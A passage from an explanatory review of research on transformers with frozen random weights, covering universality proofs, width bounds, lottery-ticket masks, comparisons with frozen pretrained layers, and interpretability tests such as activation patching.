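The equations form a tree. Each first-layer head is a branch that splits into one branch for each second-layer head, and so on. A complete path contains one head per layer, so there are *H*<sup>*L*</sup> paths. Each path ends with a final equation that makes the output match.

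Liu and colleagues also build this tree explicitly in their proof, using a network of zeros and ones. Its embedding has a separate block of entries for each point in the tree, and the fixed value matrices only move the blocks to where the next layer reads them. In a random network, the same information is spread across all entries of the embedding.

With two or more heads, the total number of equations per token, and therefore the sufficient width, is

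$$\bar m=\frac{2H(H^L-1)}{H-1}\,d+H^L v$$

In their experiment on parentheses, the models had 4 heads, 2 layers, a head size of 24 and a vocabulary of 4.

| What has to match | Matrices | Columns in each | Equations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer queries and keys | 4 × 2 = 8 | 24 | 192 |
| Second-layer queries and keys | 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 | 24 | 768 |
| Outputs | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 | 64 |
| Total | | | 1,024 |

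The queries and keys account for 960 equations and the outputs for 64, so a width of 1,024 is enough. At that width, the embedding has 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 entries, while a target in this class has only 3,072 weights (eight heads, each with four matrices of 96 entries). The embedding is therefore large enough to store all of the target's weights.

The model also has an unusual shape. In a standard transformer, the width equals the number of heads *H* times the head size *d*, which here would be 96. The first layer's queries and keys alone require 2*Hd* equations per token, twice the width of a standard transformer, so the proof never applies to transformers of the standard shape, including the random transformers of Zhong and Andreas. Those may still solve individual tasks, which is much easier than reproducing every transformer in a class.

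### How much width depth requires

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A model with 12 heads and 12 layers, like the smallest GPT-2, has 12<sup>12</sup> paths, or about 9 trillion, and the formula requires a width even larger than that.

Liu and colleagues prove that any method of this kind needs exponential width. If the fixed model reproduces the target's attention patterns, then

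$$m\ge H^{L/2}$$

For 12 heads and 12 layers, this is 12<sup>6</sup>, or about 3 million, whereas the smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768.

The proof of the bound sets *v* to 1, so that the target multiplies its input by a single number along each path. The fixed model has to match all *H*<sup>*L*</sup> of these numbers, and its own number for a path is *E* times a product of fixed matrices times *U*. Both *E* and *U* can depend on the target, but they affect the result only through the matrix *UE*, which has *m*² entries. If *m*² is smaller than *H*<sup>*L*</sup>, there are more numbers to match than entries to adjust, so the fixed model cannot reproduce some targets. The bound therefore holds even when the unembedding is trained as well as the embedding.

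The lower bound covers only simulations that match the target head by head, so it does not show that random transformers need exponential width in general. A random transformer could compute the same outputs with different attention patterns, and Liu and colleagues leave the width this would need as an open problem. The proof also allows arbitrary attention patterns, including weights of exactly zero on earlier tokens, which softmax can approach but not reach. With 4 heads and 2 layers, the lower bound is only 4, while the construction uses 1,024.

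### MLPs, residual connections and normalisation

Liu and colleagues extend the exact result to transformers with gated MLPs, whose neurons multiply a nonlinear factor by a linear one. The random output weights of these neurons cannot change, so the embedding adjusts each neuron's contribution through the linear factor. Tripling that factor, for example, triples the neuron's output. Several fixed neurons can then act as differently scaled copies of one target neuron and together produce the target's output vector.

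The proof does not carry over to the ordinary MLPs in GPT-2. Tripling the input to a GELU neuron generally does not triple its output, so there is no simple way to use the embedding to set the strength of the neuron's contribution.

Gated MLPs also make the required width much larger. If each MLP in the target has 16 neurons, the parentheses example needs a width of 90,304 instead of 1,024, and the fixed model needs 11,264 neurons in its first MLP. Adding residual connections, which the theory also covers, raises the width to 140,772. (These figures follow from the paper's formulas.)

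There is no corresponding result for standard layer normalisation, probably because it divides a vector by the spread of all its entries, while the proof controls only certain dot products. Two vectors can match on those dot products and still have different spreads, so normalisation would scale them differently.

Limited numerical precision is another problem, because the columns of *R*<sub>all</sub> are independent with probability 1 but can be arbitrarily close to dependent. If the two columns in the earlier example were (1, 1) and (1, 1.001), the dot products 5 and −1 would require the embedding (6,005, −6,000). Rounding 6,005 to 6,000 would change the first dot product from 5 to 0. The theorem does not bound the size of the embedding across all draws, so it does not guarantee that a computer with a given precision can carry out the simulation. Hsu and Lai do estimate how large their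 prompt vectors have to be.

The risk is greatest when the model has the minimum width, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. *R*<sub>all</sub> is then square, and each target has only one solution. A wider model would have many solutions, and some would probably have smaller entries.

The proof also does not cover training. It constructs the embedding by solving equations whose right-hand side contains the target's weights. Gradient descent uses only examples of the task, and may never reach that embedding or any other that works.

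### What gradient descent found

Liu and colleagues tested this on parenthesis balancing and on retrieval with one to four hops. They trained both the embedding and the unembedding, although the theorem keeps the unembedding random. They averaged the results for random transformers over five draws. For comparison, they also trained the embedding and unembedding around the sparse network of zeros and ones, and trained ordinary transformers in full.

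On parentheses, the attention-only random transformer scored 94.4%, while the sparse and fully trained models both scored 100%. This is weak evidence of a complete algorithm, since a model that only counted symbols would score about 90% on strings generated this way. With residual connections and layer normalisation, the random transformer reached 100%.

Retrieval is harder to solve with a shortcut. The sequences contained up to 100 tokens and used four letters. Random guessing scores 20%. All the models had two heads.

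| Hops | Layers | Width | Fully trained, attention only | Random, attention only | Random, with residuals and normalisation | Random, with frozen MLPs as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 456 | 8.4% | 29.4% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 1,024 | 51.8% | 30.5% | 85.7% | 66.2% |
| 3 | 4 | 2,280 | 99.5% | 32.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 2,280 | 95.6% | 35.2% | 89.2% | 70.9% |

The theorem describes the attention-only models, and among these the random transformer did poorly. For one hop, full training did even worse, so there may have been no solution to find. But for three hops, full training scored 99.5% with the same number of heads and layers and the same head size.

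The proof applies to that trained model too, although the paper does not draw this conclusion. The right-hand side of the equations can be any matrix, so it can contain the products of the trained model's embedding and weights. For almost every random draw, some embedding therefore makes the random transformer reproduce the trained one exactly and score 99.5%. Gradient descent found embeddings that scored 32.6% on average. The shortfall comes from training, or possibly from limited precision, rather than from a lack of expressive power.

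Residual connections and layer normalisation raised the scores to between 85.7% and 96.1%, even though the theory does not cover models with normalisation. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to more stable training.

The initial size of the attention scores may be part of the reason. At a width of 1,024, the embeddings start with entries of about 0.02 and a length of about 0.64. The random weights are also small, so the first layer's attention scores are below 0.001 and attention is almost perfectly even. Normalisation before attention, as in GPT-2, would increase the length to 32, making the queries and keys each 50 times as large and the scores 2,500 times as large. Attention would then depend on the input from the start, and training could improve it.

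The sparse model did better than the random one. It scored 100% for every number of hops with residual connections and normalisation, and Liu and colleagues conclude that its structure makes training easier. It also avoids the precision problem, because its columns are exactly perpendicular. Both models can in theory simulate the same targets, so a frozen network's expressive power is a poor guide to how easily training can use it.

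Adding frozen random MLPs left one-hop accuracy unchanged and raised three-hop accuracy, but lowered two-hop accuracy from 85.7% to 66.2% and four-hop accuracy from 89.2% to 70.9%. The paper calls the improvement from normalisation and residual connections "robust" to adding frozen MLPs. That is true of the sparse model on two hops, which stayed at 100%, but not of the random one. These scores come from five draws and have no published spread, so one or two failed runs could account for much of the drop.

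In a further experiment on two hops, Liu and colleagues varied the width, using both the proof's proportions and the standard ones, where the width equals the number of heads times the head size. They conclude that training can find a working embedding once the model is wide enough. The proof doesn't cover the standard proportions, so success with them suggests that a random transformer can learn a task without being able to simulate every model in the class.

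### Selecting with a mask instead

Research on strong lottery tickets gives a similar result by a different method. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Hikari Otsuka and colleagues prove that for any given attention layer, a large enough random attention layer contains a subnetwork that approximates it. A mask on the random weights selects the subnetwork, and the inputs stay the same.

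Pruning can only keep a weight or set it to zero, so it cannot change a weight of 0.62 in a single random matrix to 0.27. But attention uses its matrices in pairs. The scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices, and each entry of that product is a sum of many products of individual weights. Suppose the random weights give the terms 0.62, −0.35, 0.18, −0.71 and 0.44. Keeping the first two and removing the others gives 0.27. Five terms allow 32 selections, and each additional term doubles that number, so the error can shrink very quickly as terms are added. The value and output matrices form a second pair that works the same way.

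For an input of size *d*, *H* heads and an error of at most ε, the query and key vectors need a size of roughly

$$n \gtrsim C\,d\,\log\!\left(\frac{H d^{3/2}}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where *C* is an unspecified constant and the formula leaves out a factor for the size of the inputs. The masks then exist with probability at least 1 − ε. In the researchers' experiments, the error fell as about 0.8*e*<sup>−0.06*n*</sup>, so reducing it to a tenth took about 38 more entries.

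| | Fixed universal transformer | Strong lottery ticket |
|---|---|---|
| What depends on the target | The embedding | A mask on the random weights |
| Match with the target | Exact | Approximate |
| Probability over random draws | 1 | At least 1 − ε |
| Growth of the required size with depth | Exponential, with two or more heads | At most about the square of the depth |

Depth is less of a problem with a mask than with an embedding, because the mask can make separate choices in every layer. Information in an embedding that is meant for the last layer must pass through all the earlier layers, and each head on the way changes it differently. This may also be why the random transformers in the circuit imitation experiment could copy only narrow targets. The result for whole transformers, like the one for embeddings, leaves out normalisation.

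A mask can only remove weights, so everything it keeps was already in the random network. In the universality proof, by contrast, the embedding contains products of the target's own matrices, and the random weights only have to keep the embedding's instructions distinguishable from one another.

A mask also cannot make the remaining weights larger. Otsuka and colleagues found that the initial scale of the query and key weights mattered when they searched for masks in random GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text. Multiplying both by about 2.8, the factor their theory suggests, makes the attention scores about eight times as large before pruning. The resulting subnetworks predicted text better and came closer to trained models, but even larger factors made them worse.

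## Random internals compared with pretrained ones

Another way to find out what random internals contribute is to replace them with pretrained ones. If frozen weights from a language model do no better on a new task than frozen random weights, the task probably needs only generic computation from the frozen weights. If the pretrained weights do better, pretraining has added something useful, though this may only be a better scale for the weights.

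Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, compared pretrained and random internals using the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and a width of 768. They froze its attention and MLPs and trained a linear input layer, a linear output layer, the position embeddings, and the scales and offsets of layer normalisation. Unlike Zhong and Andreas, they therefore trained a few parameters inside every layer. For small photographs, they trained about 107,000 parameters in total, or 0.086% of the model. Their control had the same design but used GPT-2's default random weights instead of the pretrained ones.

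### Seven tasks and a random control

In the bit memory task, the model receives five strings of 1,000 bits, then one of them again with about half its bits hidden, and has to restore the hidden bits. In the XOR task, it compares two five-bit strings and outputs 1 wherever they differ. ListOps consists of nested operations such as [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0], whose answer is 4.

The image tasks are MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, plus a harder version of CIFAR-10 that presents one greyscale pixel at a time. In the homology task, the model assigns a protein to one of 1,195 folds.

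The table gives test accuracy with frozen internals. For the "rescaled" column, Lu and colleagues drew random weights with the same mean and standard deviation as the pretrained weights in each layer. The LSTM has 12 layers, residual connections and position embeddings, to match the transformer.

| Task | Pretrained | Random | Random, rescaled | Random LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100% | 75.8% | 100% | 75.0% |
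| XOR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
| ListOps | 38.4% | 34.3% | 37.4% | 16.7% |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 91.7% | 97.2% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2% | 61.7% | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time | 38.6% | 36.1% | 33.1% | 10.6% |
| Protein homology | 12.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% | 8.6% |

These scores are only of historical interest, but the differences between columns are still informative. Pretrained weights scored higher than default random weights on every task except XOR, where both had perfect scores.

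The random model scored 75.8% on bit memory. A model that copied the visible half of the bits and guessed the rest would score 75%, so the random model had hardly learned to retrieve anything. But the rescaled random weights scored 100% without any circuit from pretraining. The default random weights therefore failed because of their scale or some other simple statistic, not because they lacked a learned memory mechanism.

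Rescaling also closed most of the gap on ListOps and MNIST and half of it on homology, but it made the random model worse on both versions of CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues conclude that better initial statistics cannot replace pretraining. That is right for the image tasks but understates how much initial statistics explain on the other tasks.

### How frozen layers compute XOR

XOR is addition modulo 2, the smallest case of modular addition. Suppose the input layer encodes 0 as −1 and 1 as +1 along some direction. If attention averages two bits *a* and *b*, the result *z* is −1 for two zeros, +1 for two ones, and 0 if the bits differ. A linear readout cannot give one answer for the middle value and another for both ends. Two GELU neurons with opposite weights solve this problem:

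$$\text{XOR}(a,b)=1-\frac{\text{GELU}(z)+\text{GELU}(-z)}{0.683},\qquad z=\frac{a+b}{2}$$

The two GELU terms sum to 0.683 when *z* is 1 or −1 and to 0 when *z* is 0, so the formula gives 1 for different bits and 0 for equal ones. As in modular addition, the frozen random MLP contains suitable neurons, and the output layer only has to combine them.

Attention also has to bring the matching bits together. In the five-bit task, the matching bit is always five places back, so trained position embeddings can pick it out, as they do in decimal addition. The published attention maps show this pattern in both models, but it is weaker in the random model, which also spreads some attention over the positions in between.

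Lu and colleagues ran tests in which they trained the output layer and at most one other part. The results suggest that the random model relied on something other than training the input layer, which they describe as "learning how to query the transformer".

| Trained in addition to the output layer | XOR, pretrained | XOR, random |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 50% |
| Input layer | 72% | 51% |
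| Position embeddings | 84% | 59% |
| Layer normalisation | 98% | 100% |

With random internals, training the layer normalisation was enough, even though the input encoding stayed random. The layer normalisation has 36,864 scales and offsets across all 12 layers. Doubling every scale before an attention layer doubles the queries and keys, which makes the attention scores four times as large. Setting the scales and offsets to zero almost completely switches off the attention or MLP that follows, so only the residual connection carries information past it. Training can therefore sharpen attention in some random layers and bypass others.

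The XOR result is weaker evidence for embedding-only training because Lu and colleagues do not report an XOR score for training the input layer, position embeddings and output layer together while the layer normalisation stays frozen. The five-bit task also has only 1,024 possible inputs, few enough to memorise. The pretrained model also solved XOR on 256-bit strings, where memorisation is impossible, but they report no such test for the random model.

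### The objection about learning rates and architecture

Lu and colleagues claimed that frozen pretrained transformers do about as well as fully trained ones. They used a learning rate of 0.001 on every task except homology, and took some of the fully trained scores from earlier papers. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They chose the best rate using validation data and averaged the test accuracy over three runs.

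| Task | Frozen random | Frozen pretrained | Fully trained from random weights | Fully trained from pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 38.9% | 46.1% | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 66.3% | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time | 44.2% | 54.7% | 62.0% | 67.8% |

Fully trained models did better than frozen ones on all four tasks. The original learning rate had favoured the frozen models because it was just below the rate at which fully trained models became much worse.

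Pretrained internals still outperformed random ones, but the size of the advantage changed. On MNIST, it shrank from 6.3 percentage points to 0.5, so most of the original gap came from how the models were trained. On the one-pixel version of CIFAR-10, it grew from 2.5 points to 10.5. The ListOps scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because Rothermel and colleagues also repaired the data. The original code had cut every sequence off at 512 tokens and dropped the closing brackets, which made the long problems impossible to solve.

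A separate objection is that the transformer architecture, rather than pretraining, may explain part of the result. On CIFAR-10, replacing a random LSTM with a random transformer adds 18.2 percentage points of accuracy, while replacing the random transformer with a pretrained one adds 6.5. Lu and colleagues credit the architecture with most of the improvement over the random LSTM. The June 2021 version of their preprint does not address the criticism of their learning rate, which came later.

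In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) attributes the objection about architecture to a 2021 paper by Naik and Gupta, and says that they narrowed the original claim by varying the learning rate. Those experiments match the work of Rothermel and colleagues, so the attribution is probably a mistake. Bektursun also replies with a new random control for a much larger pretrained model.

### Frozen slices of Gemma 4

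The pretrained model is Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight language model from Google with 60 layers and a width of 5,376. Bektursun took six layers from the middle, froze them, and trained an interface around them to process bit strings. The random control has six GPT-2-style layers of the same width, initialised randomly as in GPT-2. In the main comparison, each model has about 6.1 million trained parameters, including those in the input and output layers, an adapter and an external memory.

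The scores are the share of wrong bits on sequences of length 30, where guessing gives 0.5. Rule 90 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes step by step. Each new cell is the XOR of its two neighbours in the previous row.

| Task | Pretrained Gemma layers | Random, first run | Random, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.181 | 0.283 | 0.308 |
| Binary addition | 0.209 | 0.380 | 0.379 |
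| Rule 90 | 0.252 | 0.474 | 0.493 |

On Rule 90, the random model never began to fit the training data. Its training loss stayed near 0.693, the value for guessing, for all 50,000 steps.

Bektursun concludes that architecture alone is not enough. The experiment shows this for one random design, but there are reasons for caution. The table has two random runs, although the paper's limitations mention three, and Bektursun reports no search for a better learning rate for them. The control also has fewer frozen parameters than Gemma, about 2.1 billion instead of 2.9 billion, so the two differ in more than their weights. Bektursun is an independent researcher, and the preprint names no journal or conference, so it has probably not been peer reviewed.

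Bektursun describes length 20 as the edge of the training range for Rule 90, so the scores at length 30 partly measure generalisation to longer inputs. At length 20, the pretrained layers had an error of 0.0002, while the two random runs had errors of 0.459 and 0.486, so longer inputs do not explain the random model's failure on this task. The random model did learn something on copying and addition, but the published scores do not separate how well it learned those tasks from how well it generalised to longer inputs.

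A second random control, which used Gemma's own layer design with random weights, complicates the conclusion about architecture. Bektursun discounts it because Gemma does not divide its attention scores by the square root of the key dimension, so with random weights each position attends almost entirely to one other position. Yet on Rule 90 this model did better than the supposedly fairer control, with an error of 0.278 at length 10 compared with the other's 0.422 and 0.462. Random networks of the same width can evidently differ a lot, so neither control represents random internals in general.

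The gap between pretrained and random weights also varies across simulated robot tasks. With a single frozen layer, pretrained weights had a 60% success rate at moving cubes, compared with about 1% for random Gemma weights, though one of the three pretrained runs collapsed to zero. On another manipulation task, random Gemma weights reached 87%, compared with 97% for pretrained ones.

A small transformer with 6.4 million parameters, trained from scratch, had lower errors than the frozen Gemma layers on copying (0.068) and Rule 90 (0.164). The frozen layers did much better on associative recall, a retrieval task, with an error of 0.05 compared with 0.44. Of the four tasks, associative recall is the closest to the lookup task that random transformers solve, but Bektursun does not report the random control's score on it.

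### What the pretrained layers contain

Bektursun also looked for which parts of the pretrained layers the models use for the new tasks. The study measured how strongly each of the 192 attention heads attends to matching words in English sentences, then switched off one head at a time in the models trained on bit strings. Five heads accounted for the one or two largest effects on each task, and four of them were among the 38 that scored highest for matching words. Five heads picked at random would include at least four from that group about 0.6% of the time.

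We would expect this if the trained interface used a mechanism already in the frozen weights. However, keeping those four heads and switching off the other 188 left every task at or near chance, so the four heads are not a complete circuit. The frozen weights had also already learned to match words, so the result gives no reason to expect similar heads in random weights.

### Why random internals fail here and succeed elsewhere

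Random transformers can learn ten-digit decimal addition perfectly, so the poor result on binary addition needs an explanation. The experiments differ in several ways. The table compares only the random models. Its values for attention scores are estimates of their typical size before training, calculated as 0.02² times the width, assuming all three use GPT-2's standard deviation of 0.02.

| | Zhong and Andreas | Lu and colleagues | Bektursun |
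|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen layers | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Width | 1,024 | 768 | 5,376 |
| Initial attention scores | 0.41 | 0.31 | 2.2 |
| Trained position embeddings | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Trained layer normalisation | No | Yes | None listed |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Training sequences | 10 million | Until convergence | 1.6 million |

Position information may be the most important difference. Copying, addition and Rule 90 all require the model to find bits at particular distances. On decimal addition, freezing the position embeddings cut the random transformer's accuracy by about half. Bektursun does not list a trained position table in the interface for the bit tasks, whereas the pretrained layers already contain heads that attend to the preceding token. Without a good way to locate neighbouring cells, the random model could fail on Rule 90 even if its MLPs could compute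 XOR.

Another possible explanation is the scale of the attention scores. In Bektursun's random model, a typical score is 2.2, so a position one standard deviation above the mean gets about nine times the average position's weight, compared with 1.5 times in Zhong and Andreas's models. Each layer therefore starts by arbitrarily weighting some positions much more heavily than others. Training the input can override this weighting in the first layer, but it has less control over the next five.

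Depth probably makes this harder, since random transformers that solved decimal addition with two layers failed with eight. But the accuracy of Lu and colleagues' random models on CIFAR-10 rose from 61.7% with 12 layers to 65.7% with 36, though the larger model was also wider. On ListOps, a random model with only its output layer and layer normalisation trained scored 16% with two layers and 35% with six. When they trained only the output layer, models with 12 and 24 random layers both scored 17%. Training layer normalisation may therefore make deep random networks usable, although the faulty ListOps data make these scores hard to interpret.

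Optimisation could also explain part of the failure. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the random model needed about 40 times as many training steps as the pretrained one to learn XOR, so a limit of 50,000 steps could make slow learning look like an inability to learn. Bektursun's random model was also trained on less than a sixth as many sequences as Zhong and Andreas's random transformers.

The size of the trained interface seems less important, at least for pretrained weights. Bektursun reduced it from 6.1 million parameters to 113,000 and used three frozen layers instead of six. The error hardly changed on associative recall but rose from 0.156 to 0.225 on copying. Bektursun did not report the same test with random weights.

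Researchers have tested the effects of weight scale, layer normalisation, depth and learning rate, but mostly on other tasks and not in Bektursun's random control. Rule 90 would be a good task to start with, because the random model failed on it even with its training data. Adding a trained position table to that model and changing nothing else would show whether it couldn't do the computation or only couldn't locate the right cells.

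## Learned algorithm or random computation: the arguments and the tests

Comparing random internals with pretrained ones shows what pretraining adds, but doesn't explain why random internals work at all. There are three possible explanations, which differ mainly in where the information about the task is located.

### Three readings

On the selection reading, the frozen random weights already contain a circuit for the task, and training only finds the directions that lead into it. The embedding then contains little beyond those directions. Success should depend on the random draw, because only some draws will contain the circuit. Wider networks should succeed more often, since they have more random weights in which a circuit can occur by chance.

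On the program reading, the frozen layers are a general-purpose interpreter and the embedding contains the algorithm. Nearly every draw of the random weights should work if the network is wide enough, and harder tasks should need more trained parameters. The embedding fits only the draw it was trained with, as compiled software runs on only one type of processor. The sparse network of Liu and colleagues is a clear example because its zeros and ones contain no information about the parenthesis and retrieval tasks it can solve. Hsu and Lai's prompts go further and involve no training.

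On the random-features interpretation, the frozen layers only produce many fixed nonlinear mixtures of the input, and the unembedding weights them to get the answer. No intermediate steps correspond to an algorithm. If so, nearly every random initialization of the frozen layers should work, and switching to a new one should require retraining only the unembedding. The method should fail when the network has to pick out one position among many.

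Zhong and Andreas report perfect scores on the four algorithmic tasks "consistently across restarts", with ten restarts per task. If only half of all random draws of the weights worked, ten successes in a row would have a probability of about 0.1%, so the necessary circuits cannot be rare. But if almost every draw contains them, the particular weights matter very little even under the selection reading. That reading then differs from the program reading only in how much the embedding has to specify.

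### What a random network can "already" do

Zhong and Andreas infer from successful embedding-only training that the random model "can already perform the target task", and that training only has to find an encoding of the inputs and outputs. This is true in the sense that some embedding and unembedding make the frozen layers produce the right answers, but the existence of such a pair does not show how much the frozen layers contribute.

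Suppose a network receives a number *n* as a single input token and has to output *n*² modulo 199, which is 26 when *n* is 15. Training could give the token 15 a long embedding that points in the unembedding's direction for 26, and the residual connection would carry this embedding to the output. The frozen layers also add vectors, but layer normalisation fixes the size of their inputs, which limits the size of their outputs, so a long enough embedding outweighs them.

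The same method works for any list of 199 answers, even a random one, and for any frozen layers. The network would get a perfect score because the embedding is a lookup table, so the score would not be evidence that its random weights could already square numbers.

Some tasks with many tokens are nearly as easy. Dong and colleagues found that MixiT, whose attention pattern is fixed and random, classified the sentiment of Yelp reviews slightly better than a fully trained transformer. They conclude that the token embeddings taken together largely determine the sentiment. A table with a positive or negative score for each word would provide most of the information needed, and the internals would only have to average the scores.

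Modular addition is different, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the frozen layers could only add up separate contributions from *a* and *b*. The score for an answer *c* would then be

$$s_c(a,b)=\alpha_c(a)+\beta_c(b)$$

where training can choose the functions α and β freely. Now add up the score of the correct answer over all pairs, and do the same for the answer that is one too high. With subscripts taken modulo *p*, both totals come to the same number:

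$$\sum_{a,b}s_{a+b}(a,b)=\sum_{a,b}s_{a+b+1}(a,b)=\sum_c\left(\sum_a\alpha_c(a)+\sum_b\beta_c(b)\right)$$

The two totals are equal because, for each *c*, every *a* and every *b* occurs exactly once in each sum. If the correct answer always had the higher score, the first total would be larger than the second. Some pairs must therefore have a wrong or tied answer, whatever the embedding contains, so the frozen layers have to combine the two numbers nonlinearly.

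The table shows how the work could divide between the trained and frozen parts on each task.

| Task | What the trained tables can hold | What the frozen layers have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Each number's place on several circles | A sum and a nonlinear function of it |
| Lookup | Which query belongs to which marker, and the output for each value | Attention that selects a position according to the input |
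| Decimal addition | The value of each digit and the distances between matching digits | Attention by position, and a nonlinear function of a few digits |
| Parentheses | +1 and −1 for the two symbols | Running averages and a check for a negative balance |
| Memorisation | An arbitrary vector for each integer | A separate response to each of 262,144 pairs |

On the first four tasks, the frozen layers contribute operations that are not specific to the task. A more accurate inference would be that random transformers can already average, compare and multiply. Zhong and Andreas accept something close to this for memorisation, writing that the embeddings have to specify the whole function. Arithmetic differs in that a few regular vectors are enough to specify it.

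### Familiar attention maps and circles

Zhong and Andreas also point to two patterns known from fully trained networks: the attention maps of an induction head and the circular embedding in modular addition. The circle is in a trained part of the network, so all three readings can explain it. Kernel machines also learned modular arithmetic once their inputs were in cyclic order, although they have no internals from which to select a circuit.

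Attention maps are hard to interpret because networks that solve the same task can have very different ones. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues show this for the task of predicting the next bracket in strings with several types of bracket, such as "[()]". They prove that a two-layer transformer can solve the task without each position attending to the last bracket that is still open, even though that bracket determines which closing bracket is allowed next.

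In their proof, the first layer supplies the type and nesting depth of each bracket. A matched pair has no effect on what may follow it, so the second layer only has to make the two brackets' contributions cancel. If the opening bracket contributes a vector *v* and the closing one contributes −*v*, they cancel whenever both receive the same attention weight, whether that is 0.3 or 0.01. The condition restricts how attention is divided within a pair but not how much each pair gets, so even uniform attention satisfies it.

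Under mild assumptions, this cancellation is also necessary for optimal predictions at every length. If a pair left a remainder, the remainders from thousands of copies of that pair in a string would add up until the network could no longer detect the bracket it needs for its prediction.

Trained networks show the same variety. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of fewer than 28 symbols with two types of bracket, and all of them reached at least 97% accuracy. They compared the attention maps from 40 random initialisations on one example string. The average squared difference between two maps was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random maps. Networks with fixed uniform attention scored over 99%.

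An attention map from a parenthesis task is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm. Maps from the lookup task are more informative, because solving it requires some head to select the right position, which nearly even attention cannot do. They still do not show whether the head's ability to select that position came mainly from the embedding or from the particular draw of random weights.

### Reading the weights

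Zhong and Andreas warn against inspecting weight matrices without the data, and random transformers are an extreme case of the problem. If two of these models start from the same random draw and one learns decimal addition while the other learns parenthesis balancing, their 25 million internal weights are identical although they compute different functions. Similarly, Wen and colleagues prove that for any one weight matrix in a large random transformer, there are two pruned versions of the network that agree on that matrix but approximate different target transformers.

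However, the embedding is also a parameter matrix. Training changed only the embedding and unembedding, so analyzing them together with the frozen weights can still recover a mechanism. For instance, in Liu and colleagues' proof, multiplying the embedding by the first layer's frozen query matrix recovers the simulated transformer's query matrix exactly.

For the lookup task, researchers could similarly compute the second layer's query vector for each of the 31 query tokens and the key vector that each of the 31 markers produces after the first layer has copied it, then take all 961 dot products. If the network has an induction head, each query should have its largest dot product with the matching marker. The calculation needs no test sequences, but it is approximate unless it accounts for layer normalisation and the first MLP, so researchers would still have to check it on real inputs.

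Wen and colleagues also accept that whole-network analysis can succeed. They criticize methods that examine one component at a time, and write that their results do not contradict work on complete circuits. Zhong and Andreas suggest using random transformers to test other interpretability tools, such as sparse autoencoders, which break hidden vectors down into candidate features and might also find plausible features in random layers.

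### Tests that could separate the readings

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* reports none of the interventions in the table below. Its experiments allow a partial comparison of models with similar numbers of trained parameters. The paper leaves open how training only the embeddings relates to training the full model.

| Test | Selection | Program | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
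| Replace the internals, keep the embedding, retrain the unembedding | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Block the directions the embedding uses, then retrain it | Fails unless other copies of the circuit exist | Works | Works |
| Copy an intermediate value from one input to another | Output changes as the algorithm predicts | Output changes as the algorithm predicts | No clean effect |
| Test on longer inputs | Works if the circuit is general | Works if the program is general | Usually fails |
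| Restrict the embedding to a few random directions | Fails | Fails once the program no longer fits | Works if the encoding is simple |
| Put the initial internals back after full training | Partly works if full training refines the same circuit | Fails | Fails until the unembedding is retrained |

#### Replacing the internals

Moving the trained embedding and unembedding to a new random draw of the internals without retraining would not distinguish between the three readings, because under each of them training fits these parts to one draw. This test would only identify tasks like the squaring example, in which the embedding holds the answers and the internals hardly matter.

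Retraining the unembedding makes the test more informative. Zhong and Andreas have already run the control for modular addition and found that a random embedding with a trained unembedding did no better than guessing. If replacing the random embedding with a circular one from another network raised accuracy to nearly 100%, the embedding would be supplying the structure and the frozen layers would be interchangeable.

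The lookup task should give the opposite result. The vector for the final b fits the old query and key matrices, so attention in the new network would be spread almost evenly. Accuracy should fall to about 17%, the score from counting values.

#### Blocking directions

Removing the main directions from a trained network is likely to damage it whichever interpretation is correct. A better test would be to forbid those directions during training. Researchers could retrain the network with every embedding vector required to be perpendicular to the ten largest principal components of the first run's embedding, then repeat the procedure with the new components.

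If the network learned just as quickly after each round of blocking, the random weights would contain many equivalent ways to compute the answer. If it failed after one or two rounds, the first run had probably found something unusual in the weights. A width of 1,024 allows about 100 rounds of ten directions each, although the shrinking space would eventually cause its own problems. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen directions would serve as a control.

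#### Patching

Activation patching tests whether an intermediate value has the effect an algorithm requires. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy part of a hidden vector from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes as expected. In decimal addition, for example, copying the part that represents a carry should raise the next digit by one.

It is often unclear which part of the vector to copy, so researchers train a map to find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an arbitrarily complex map can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In one experiment, they used language models with random weights and the task of working out which person in a sentence receives something. The patched models behaved exactly as the algorithm predicted, although they could not do the task on their own.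 The trained map had supplied the algorithm, much as the embedding supplies the answers in the squaring example.

Restricting the map to linear functions reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example from grammar. Suppose a hidden vector has two entries. The first is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and the network ignores it. The second is −0.5 for both phrases and determines the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are".

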